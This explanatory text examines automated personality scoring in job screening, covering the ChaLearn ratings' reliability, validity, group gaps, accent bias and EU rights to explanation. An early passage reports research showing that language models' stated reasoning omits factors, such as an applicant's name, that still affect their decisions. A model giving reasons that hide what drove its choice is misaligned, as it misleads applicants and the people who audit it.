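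A company can test whether a task requires written reasoning by running the same applications with and without it. If the decisions match for nearly every applicant, the model does not need the reasoning to reach them. It may still use the reasoning when it is there, so the company would also have to edit the written reasons and see whether the decisions change.

Using a model with more reasoning training may not help either. Arcuschin and colleagues compared QwQ-32B, a reasoning model, with a related model that had no such training. On loan applications, the procedure discarded 97.0% and 97.2% of the proposed factors because the models cited them, and it found the same number of unverbalised factors in each model. A reasoning model could therefore add up Mira's employment dates correctly, show every step, and still treat her differently because of her name.

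## Whether apparent personality is a good and lawful reason

Suppose the traits-only system rejects Mira, and an engineer confirms that her agreeableness score of 0.25 kept her from getting an interview. The stated reason is then faithful, but it may still be a bad reason. It would be a good one if most viewers of the clip formed the same impression of her, she also made that impression on other days, the impression was accurate, agreeableness mattered in the job, and the score was not a proxy for her sex, ethnicity or age.

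Psychologists ask such questions about any measure they use to select people. *Psychology Meets Machine Learning* (Liem, Langer and colleagues, 2018) explains that a measure is reliable if it gives consistent results across raters and occasions. Its validity is the degree to which theory and evidence support a particular reading of its scores, for example as a sign of future job performance. The paper adds that machine-learning researchers hardly ever question whether their labels measure what they are supposed to.

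### Agreement between raters

In the ChaLearn check in which 12 people compared the same clips, they agreed most on conscientiousness and least on openness. The entropy of their answers was 0.72 for conscientiousness, equivalent to a split of about 80% to 20%, and 0.85 for openness, or about 72% to 28%. With those splits, two of the 12 picked at random would agree on who looks more organised about 65% of the time and on who looks more imaginative about 56% of the time, compared with 50% if they guessed. These percentages are approximate because the entropies are averages over easy and hard pairs.

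If twelve people guessed by tossing coins, their average entropy would be about 0.94 rather than 1, because they would often split 7 to 5 or 8 to 4. The result for openness is therefore closer to guessing than to agreement, although it is reliably better than chance.

Averaging more raters' judgements gives a steadier score. In *Automated Video Interview Personality Assessments* (Hickman, Bosch and colleagues, 2021), raters watched mock job interviews and judged the speakers' Big Five traits. In one sample, reliability averaged 0.46 across the traits for a single rater and 0.72 for the raters' combined judgement, where 1 means no disagreement. But averaging only removes the quirks of individual raters. If most of them think a certain accent sounds unfriendly, adding more raters makes the score more consistent without making it fairer.

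### The same person on another day

The workers scored the same person differently even between clips of the same video, with an average standard deviation of 0.064 for the interview score and 0.071 for agreeableness. In the example where the interview score fell from 0.67 to 0.46, the speaker's five trait scores also fell, with agreeableness dropping from 0.55 to 0.42.

Mira was only 0.0325 short of the cut-off. If her clips' scores averaged 0.4675 with a standard deviation of 0.064, about 31% of them would reach 0.50. A real system's scores may vary less, since Kaya and colleagues found that theirs gave very similar scores to clips from the same video. Some of the variation comes from the workers, because different people judged different clips.

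Escalante and colleagues also compared videos from the same YouTube account, for the 181 accounts with more than one. The interview scores varied less between these videos (0.054) than between clips of one video. This may be because they averaged the clips of each video before comparing videos, which cancels some of the noise. That is more likely than their explanation, that different workers judged the clips, because different workers judged the videos too.

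Score changes caused by things unrelated to the person are a more serious problem. In 2021, reporters at the Bavarian public broadcaster Bayerischer Rundfunk tested a commercial system from the Munich company Retorio, which produced Big Five profiles from short videos. When they digitally added a bookshelf behind the speaker, her scores changed, although her face, voice and words were the same. The scores also changed when an actress put on glasses or a headscarf. The bookshelf revealed nothing about the speaker because the reporters had added it, although what a person wears may reveal something about her.

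Text-based products have similar faults. *Resume Format, LinkedIn URLs and Other Unexpected Influences on AI Personality Prediction* (Rhea, Markey and colleagues, 2022) audited Humantic AI and Crystal, two products that predict personality for employers. Crystal frequently gave the same résumé different scores as a PDF and as plain text. Humantic AI persistently linked candidates to other data, often incorrectly, so a candidate's profile could depend on information about somebody else. The auditors concluded that neither product was a valid testing instrument.

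Hickman and colleagues tested stability with 99 people who each gave two interviews. The researchers had trained models on the words, voices and facial movements in three other samples. The table shows average correlations for the models that learned from raters, whom the study calls interviewers.

| Trait | Model's scores in the two interviews | Model against interviewers | Interviewers against self-reports |
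|---|---|---|---|
| Extraversion | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.33 |
| Agreeableness | 0.43 | 0.34 | 0.30 |
| Conscientiousness | 0.65 | 0.42 | 0.09 |
| Emotional stability | 0.23 | 0.27 | 0.20 |
| Openness | 0.52 | 0.35 | 0.15 |

If the scores follow a bell curve, someone who scored above average on extraversion in the first interview would do so again about 75% of the time. For agreeableness this falls to 64%, and for emotional stability to 57%. Scores from personality questionnaires are noticeably more stable.

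Part of the instability comes from people telling different stories in different interviews. An earlier version of the models, which counted only broad categories of words such as "negative emotion", was more stable than the later one, which also counted specific words and phrases. A company could improve stability by using broader categories, though the scores might then match the interviewers' ratings less closely.

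### Impressions and measured traits

The interviewers' impressions agree modestly with people's reports about themselves on extraversion and agreeableness, and hardly at all on conscientiousness (last column of the table).

Models trained to predict the self-reports did worse than the interviewers. Their predictions correlated with the self-reports at 0.12 on average, and at less than 0.10 when Hickman and colleagues applied them to people who had answered different interview questions. This matters because some vendors let employers use their models with new questions. The models trained on interviewers' ratings transferred much better, with an average correlation of 0.37 in the other samples.

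Other studies found similar results. *Validity Evidence for Off-the-Shelf Language-Based Personality Assessment Using Video Interviews* (Hickman, Tay and Woo, 2019) found that a ready-made language tool gave no valid scores for extraversion or conscientiousness, and that its neuroticism scores correlated with people's ratings in the opposite direction from expected. Stevenor and colleagues applied models trained on low-stakes interviews to 107 people in high-stakes ones. The models' scores were closer to the interviewers' ratings than to ratings by the applicants themselves or their referees.

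None of this proves that the interviewers were wrong about people. Self-reports have faults of their own, especially when a job is at stake and applicants want to look good. Hickman and colleagues draw on the Realistic Accuracy Model, a theory by the psychologist David Funder, in which an accurate judgement of a trait needs four things:

1. The trait produces relevant behaviour.
2. The observer has a chance to see that behaviour.
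3. The observer notices it.
4. The observer interprets it correctly.

Observer ratings may be more accurate than self-reports for traits that people like to credit themselves with, such as agreeableness and conscientiousness, but they are probably less accurate for traits that mostly show in private thoughts and feelings, such as emotional stability.

The correlation between interviewers' ratings and self-reports limits how accurate both can be. Suppose the ratings correlate with people's true conscientiousness at a, self-reports correlate with it at b, and the errors in the two are unrelated. The ratings and self-reports then correlate at a × b. If that product is 0.09 and b is 0.70, a is only 0.13. If both are equally accurate, a and b are each 0.30. For agreeableness, the ratings and self-reports correlate at 0.30, so if b is 0.70, a is 0.43, and strangers may well detect something real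 about Mira. But these raters watched whole interviews, while the ChaLearn workers had about 15 seconds and one question about who looked more "authentic".

A model can also reproduce a rating using signs that are poor evidence of the trait. In all three samples, the models gave higher conscientiousness scores to people who said more and used longer words, and higher agreeableness scores to people who used phrases containing "help". Hickman and colleagues consider such signs relevant to the traits, but candidates who know about them can easily imitate them. In the study by Stevenor and colleagues, every trait score except emotional stability correlated strongly with the number of words, so a low conscientiousness score may partly have reflected a short answer.

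### The trait and the job

Even an accurate trait score is a poor reason if the trait doesn't matter in the job. Liem and colleagues explain that employers usually start by analysing what the job involves, then derive the required knowledge, skills, abilities and traits, and only then choose how to measure them. A surgeon needs attention to detail and tolerance of stress, for example, so the selection procedure should measure those. The ChaLearn organisers reversed this order. Their interview score isn't tied to any particular job, so it can't show that agreeableness matters in one.

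Conscientiousness is the trait most likely to matter in almost every job, and according to Hickman and colleagues, personality predicts performance in a wide range of jobs. But evidence from questionnaires doesn't necessarily apply to strangers' impressions. Suppose self-reported conscientiousness correlates with job performance at 0.20, and strangers' impressions correlate with the self-reports at 0.09. If the impressions predict performance only through what the questionnaire measures, their correlation with performance is 0.20 × 0.09, or about 0.02.

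Researchers have little direct evidence on how automated trait scores relate to job performance. Stevenor and colleagues followed up 25 people and found weak to moderate correlations between the scores and supervisors' ratings, none of them statistically significant. With so few people, a correlation has to reach about 0.40 to be significant, so the study could easily have missed a useful correlation.

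Hickman and colleagues used academic results instead. Trait scores from their models slightly improved predictions of high-school grades and mathematics test scores, even predictions that already used self-reports and interviewers' ratings. But in one sample, people with higher predicted agreeableness tended to have lower mathematics scores, with correlations of −0.24 and −0.22 for two sets of models. A formula that always rewards agreeableness, like the one that rejected Mira, might therefore favour weaker candidates for a job that needs mathematics.

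The strongest evidence for automated interviews concerns competencies (work-related skills and behaviour) rather than personality. In *Psychometric Properties of Automated Video Interview Competency Assessments*, Liff, Mondragon and colleagues (2024) trained models on interviews with real applicants. The scores correlated at 0.24 with job performance in five organisations and at 0.72 between repeated interviews, and they differed little between demographic groups. At 0.24, someone with an above-average score has about a 58% chance of performing above average. That is useful when a company hires thousands of people, but it is weak evidence about one candidate. Mondragon has been chief industrial-organisational psychologist at HireVue, which sells automated interviews, so independent replication would be valuable.

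Apparent personality is easiest to defend as a reason for hiring in jobs where first impressions are part of the work, such as a receptionist's. If strangers find Mira cold on video, visitors may find her cold at the front desk too. The employer would still have to show that impressions from a video predict visitors' reactions in person. Some reactions are also not a legitimate basis for hiring. In *Bougnaoui* (2017), the EU Court of Justice held that a customer's wish not to deal with an employee in a headscarf is not a genuine requirement of the job.

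### Differences between groups

Escalante and colleagues had the ChaLearn speakers labelled by sex and apparent ethnicity, and counted a clip as "invited" if its interview score was above average. The table uses their group names.

| Group | Share invited |
|---|---|
| Men | 0.495 |
| Women | 0.560 |
| Asian | 0.562 |
| Caucasian | 0.539 |
| Afro-American | 0.444 |

The rate for Afro-American speakers is 82% of the rate for Caucasian speakers and 79% of the rate for Asian speakers. These crowd workers would narrowly have failed US regulators' rule of thumb that a group's selection rate should be at least 80% of the highest group's rate.

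A stricter cut-off would widen the relative gap. If the scores in both groups follow bell curves with the same spread, rates of 0.539 and 0.444 imply that the average scores are about 0.24 standard deviations apart. A company that set its cut-off to invite the top 10% of Caucasian candidates would then invite 6.4% of Afro-American candidates, or 64% of the Caucasian rate.

The workers also gave Afro-American speakers lower scores on all five traits. The correlations range from −0.053 for emotional stability to −0.100 for openness, and the correlation for the interview score is −0.068. A sizeable gap produces only a small correlation when the group is small. If one speaker in ten belongs to the group, −0.068 corresponds to a gap of about 0.23 standard deviations, which fits the invitation rates. Caucasian speakers got slightly higher scores than others on every trait, and women got higher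 scores than men on every trait except agreeableness.

Invitations also varied with age. Speakers under 19 or over 60 had less than a 50% chance of being invited. Among people of working age, the invitation rate rose with age for men and fell after 24 for women. Escalante and colleagues say that correlations confirm this preference for younger women and older men, but the correlation between age and interview score is positive for women too (0.074, against 0.126 for men). Teenagers' low scores may explain the positive correlation for women.

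These figures don't show how much of each gap is prejudice. The groups may have differed in lighting, subject or manner of speaking, and the workers never rated the same behaviour from different people. But the effect on a rejected candidate is the same whatever the cause, and a model that learns from the workers' scores will learn the gaps too.

### How a faithful reason can hide an accent

The traits-only system could treat people differently because of their accents, even though it never receives a candidate's ethnicity or accent when it computes the interview score. A company might correctly argue that the system treats everyone with the same trait scores alike, but that doesn't rule out this difference in treatment.

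Suppose Beth and Amara give the same answer in the same manner but with different accents, and the crowd workers tended to find people with Amara's accent less agreeable. The first model has learned this and gives Amara a lower agreeableness score than Beth. Both women score 0.55 on the other four traits.

| Candidate | Agreeableness | Interview score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beth | 0.40 | 0.505 | Interview |
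| Amara | 0.30 | 0.475 | Rejected for "low apparent agreeableness" |

When an engineer raises Amara's agreeableness to 0.40, her score becomes 0.505 and she gets an interview, so the stated reason passes the faithfulness test. But her agreeableness score is low because of her accent. That score correctly predicts what the workers would say about her, so this is not leakage.

To find the accent's influence, the engineer has to make a change before the model scores the traits, for example by having one speaker record the same answer in both accents and comparing the agreeableness scores. A company that tests only how the traits affect the decision would miss this influence. The company would also have to test for each characteristic separately, as with the names that sway language models without appearing in the reasons they give.

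### Criteria that change with the candidate

So far, each trait has had the same weight for everyone, but when people choose, the weight they give a trait can depend on who has it. In *Constructed Criteria*, Uhlmann and Cohen (2005) asked participants to assess applicants for police chief. Some were streetwise but had little formal education, and others were well educated but lacked street experience. Participants came to regard whichever credentials the man had as the ones the job required, though they did not see the men and women as having different strengths. When the job was a professorship in women's studies, participants shifted the criteria in favour of the woman.

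A recruiter could do the same with personality. She might say that a reserved man has the calm the job needs, but that a reserved woman lacks the energy for it. Each explanation may name something she really weighed, so a reader would have to compare the two to notice that she judges reserve differently in men and women.

Uhlmann and Cohen found that the discrimination disappeared when participants committed to criteria before learning the applicant's gender. A fixed formula has this advantage. The traits-only system gave agreeableness a weight of 0.30 before Mira applied, and it uses the same weight for every candidate. A language model that writes a new reason each time doesn't use criteria fixed in advance.

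A company can lose the advantage by choosing the formula after seeing the candidates. Suppose one finalist scores 0.70 for agreeableness and 0.50 for conscientiousness, and another scores the reverse. With weights of 0.4 for agreeableness and 0.2 for conscientiousness, the first finalist gets 0.38 and the second 0.34. Swapping the weights reverses the ranking. Either formula would give a faithful reason for the choice, so the company should also record when it chose the weights and why.

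### Explaining recruiters or screening candidates

Escalante and colleagues, who built the ChaLearn data, advise against pre-screening job candidates with tools that predict first impressions. In an earlier version of their paper, they say the main use of such predictions is to understand bias in human assessors. But in both versions they say that recruitment could benefit from automated screening in some initial stages, provided that employers combine videos with other information such as a paper résumé.

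A biased recruiter's decision is also hard to explain. A recruiter could learn from a model trained on the votes of 2,500 strangers that many people would find Mira cold at first sight, and he might then reconsider his own reaction. But explaining why he rejected her would require a model built from many of his past decisions. That model would be a surrogate for his judgement, with the same weakness as a surrogate for a network.

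Supporters justify using automated scores in selection by comparing them with human judgement. Liem and colleagues report the argument that algorithms avoid some typical human errors and could make workplaces more diverse. In an unstructured interview, two interviewers may use different standards and reach opposite conclusions about the same person, whereas a system applies one standard to everyone. Liem and colleagues also cite a study in which ethnic minority applicants considered video résumés a fairer way to present themselves than paper ones. Even without automated scores, recruiters form impressions of personality, and they usually don't record them.

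This argument supports structured interviews well, but it only weakly supports scoring apparent personality. An employer can ask every candidate the same job-related questions and rate the answers by fixed rules without scoring anyone's traits. A shared system also repeats its errors across companies. If one recruiter finds Mira cold, the next may not, but every company that buys the same system will give her roughly the same score. Liem and colleagues warn that biased data may especially harm groups who are rare in it.

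Better data could help with some of these problems. *Assessing personality traits and interview performance from asynchronous video interviews* (2025) criticises earlier competitions for relying on social-media videos and introduces 3,876 recordings of 646 people in simulated job interviews. These recordings are closer to the intended use than video blogs, though a mock interview can't show how someone later performs in the job.

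### What a rejected candidate can demand in the EU

Under European discrimination law, if an apparently neutral criterion puts people of one sex, age or ethnic group at a particular disadvantage, the employer generally has to show that it serves a legitimate aim and is appropriate and necessary. An employer who rejects Amara for low apparent agreeableness would therefore need evidence that the score predicts something the job requires, and no such evidence exists for scores like ChaLearn's.

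A candidate first has to find out the reason for the decision. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), people subject to certain automated decisions can demand "meaningful information about the logic involved". In 2018, Liem and colleagues wrote only that the regulation "may" give people a right to such transparency. The EU Court of Justice settled much of this question in February 2025 in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22). The case concerned a mobile phone company that had refused someone a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment.

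The Court held that the person is entitled to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to their data to reach the result. The explanation must be concise and intelligible, so handing over a complex formula is not enough. The Court suggested that it could be enough to say how far a change in the person's data would have changed the result. A company that claims trade secrecy must show the disputed information to a court or data protection authority, which decides how much the person may see.

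The Court did not rule on surrogate explanations, but "actually applied" is close to a requirement of faithfulness. The companies that rejected Mira would be in different positions:

- **The traits-only company** could give her the five scores and their weights, and tell her that an agreeableness score of 0.36 would have got her an interview. She could argue that this is incomplete, because it doesn't explain how her clip led to a score of 0.25.
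- **The add-on company** could not rely on its surrogate's sentence, because the surrogate played no part in the decision. The company could instead alter her clip, score it again and report truthfully what made a difference.
- **The language-model company** would have the same problem with its written reason, and the same remedy.

This right mainly concerns decisions made solely by automated means. In the 2023 *SCHUFA* case, the Court held that producing a score can itself count as such a decision if the company receiving it "draws strongly" on it. If a recruiter really considers the whole application and often departs from the score, Mira may not be able to demand this explanation.

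Article 86 of the EU's AI Act covers more of these cases. It applies when an organisation bases a decision with significant effects on the output of a high-risk system, even if a person makes the final decision. The Act lists systems for recruiting and evaluating candidates as high-risk. The affected person can demand a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision, unless other EU law provides this right.

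A surrogate's reason would not explain how the add-on system reached 0.47, so it would be a poor account of the system's role. But if the recruiter read "low apparent agreeableness" and rejected Mira because of it, the trait would have been a main element of his decision even though it played no part in the score. An honest explanation would have to include both facts.

Candidates may have to wait for the Article 86 right, although the GDPR right already applies. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026) reports that amendments in July postponed the duties for high-risk recruitment systems to 2 December 2027 and those for high-risk AI in regulated products to 2 August 2028. Article 86 is not in the chapter that contains those duties, and it was originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. But it depends on a system being high-risk, so it is uncertain how much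 a candidate can obtain under it before December 2027.

### Whether the ban on inferring emotions covers personality

Since February 2025, the AI Act has also prohibited systems that infer people's emotions in the workplace from biometric data, such as their faces or voices, except for medical or safety reasons. The European Commission's guidelines extend "workplace" to recruitment, so an employer may not use software to judge from Mira's face whether she is angry or bored in an interview.

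The Act's ban on inferring emotions does not seem to cover personality. Its examples of emotions include happiness, anger and embarrassment, which are passing states, whereas agreeableness is supposed to be a lasting disposition. The legislators also mention personality in the bans on social scoring and on predicting crimes from someone's profile, but not in the ban on inferring emotions, so it would be odd to read it into that ban.

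The line is less clear in practice. The ChaLearn workers judged emotional stability by deciding who looked more "comfortable" and who more "uneasy", and unease in a 15-second clip is arguably an emotion. The BU-NKU system took some of its face measurements from a network retrained to recognise emotions. If a system like this estimates that a candidate looks anxious and then converts that estimate into a trait score, the first step may be illegal whatever the company calls the result. A system that scores only the wording of typed answers falls outside the ban because it uses no biometric data.
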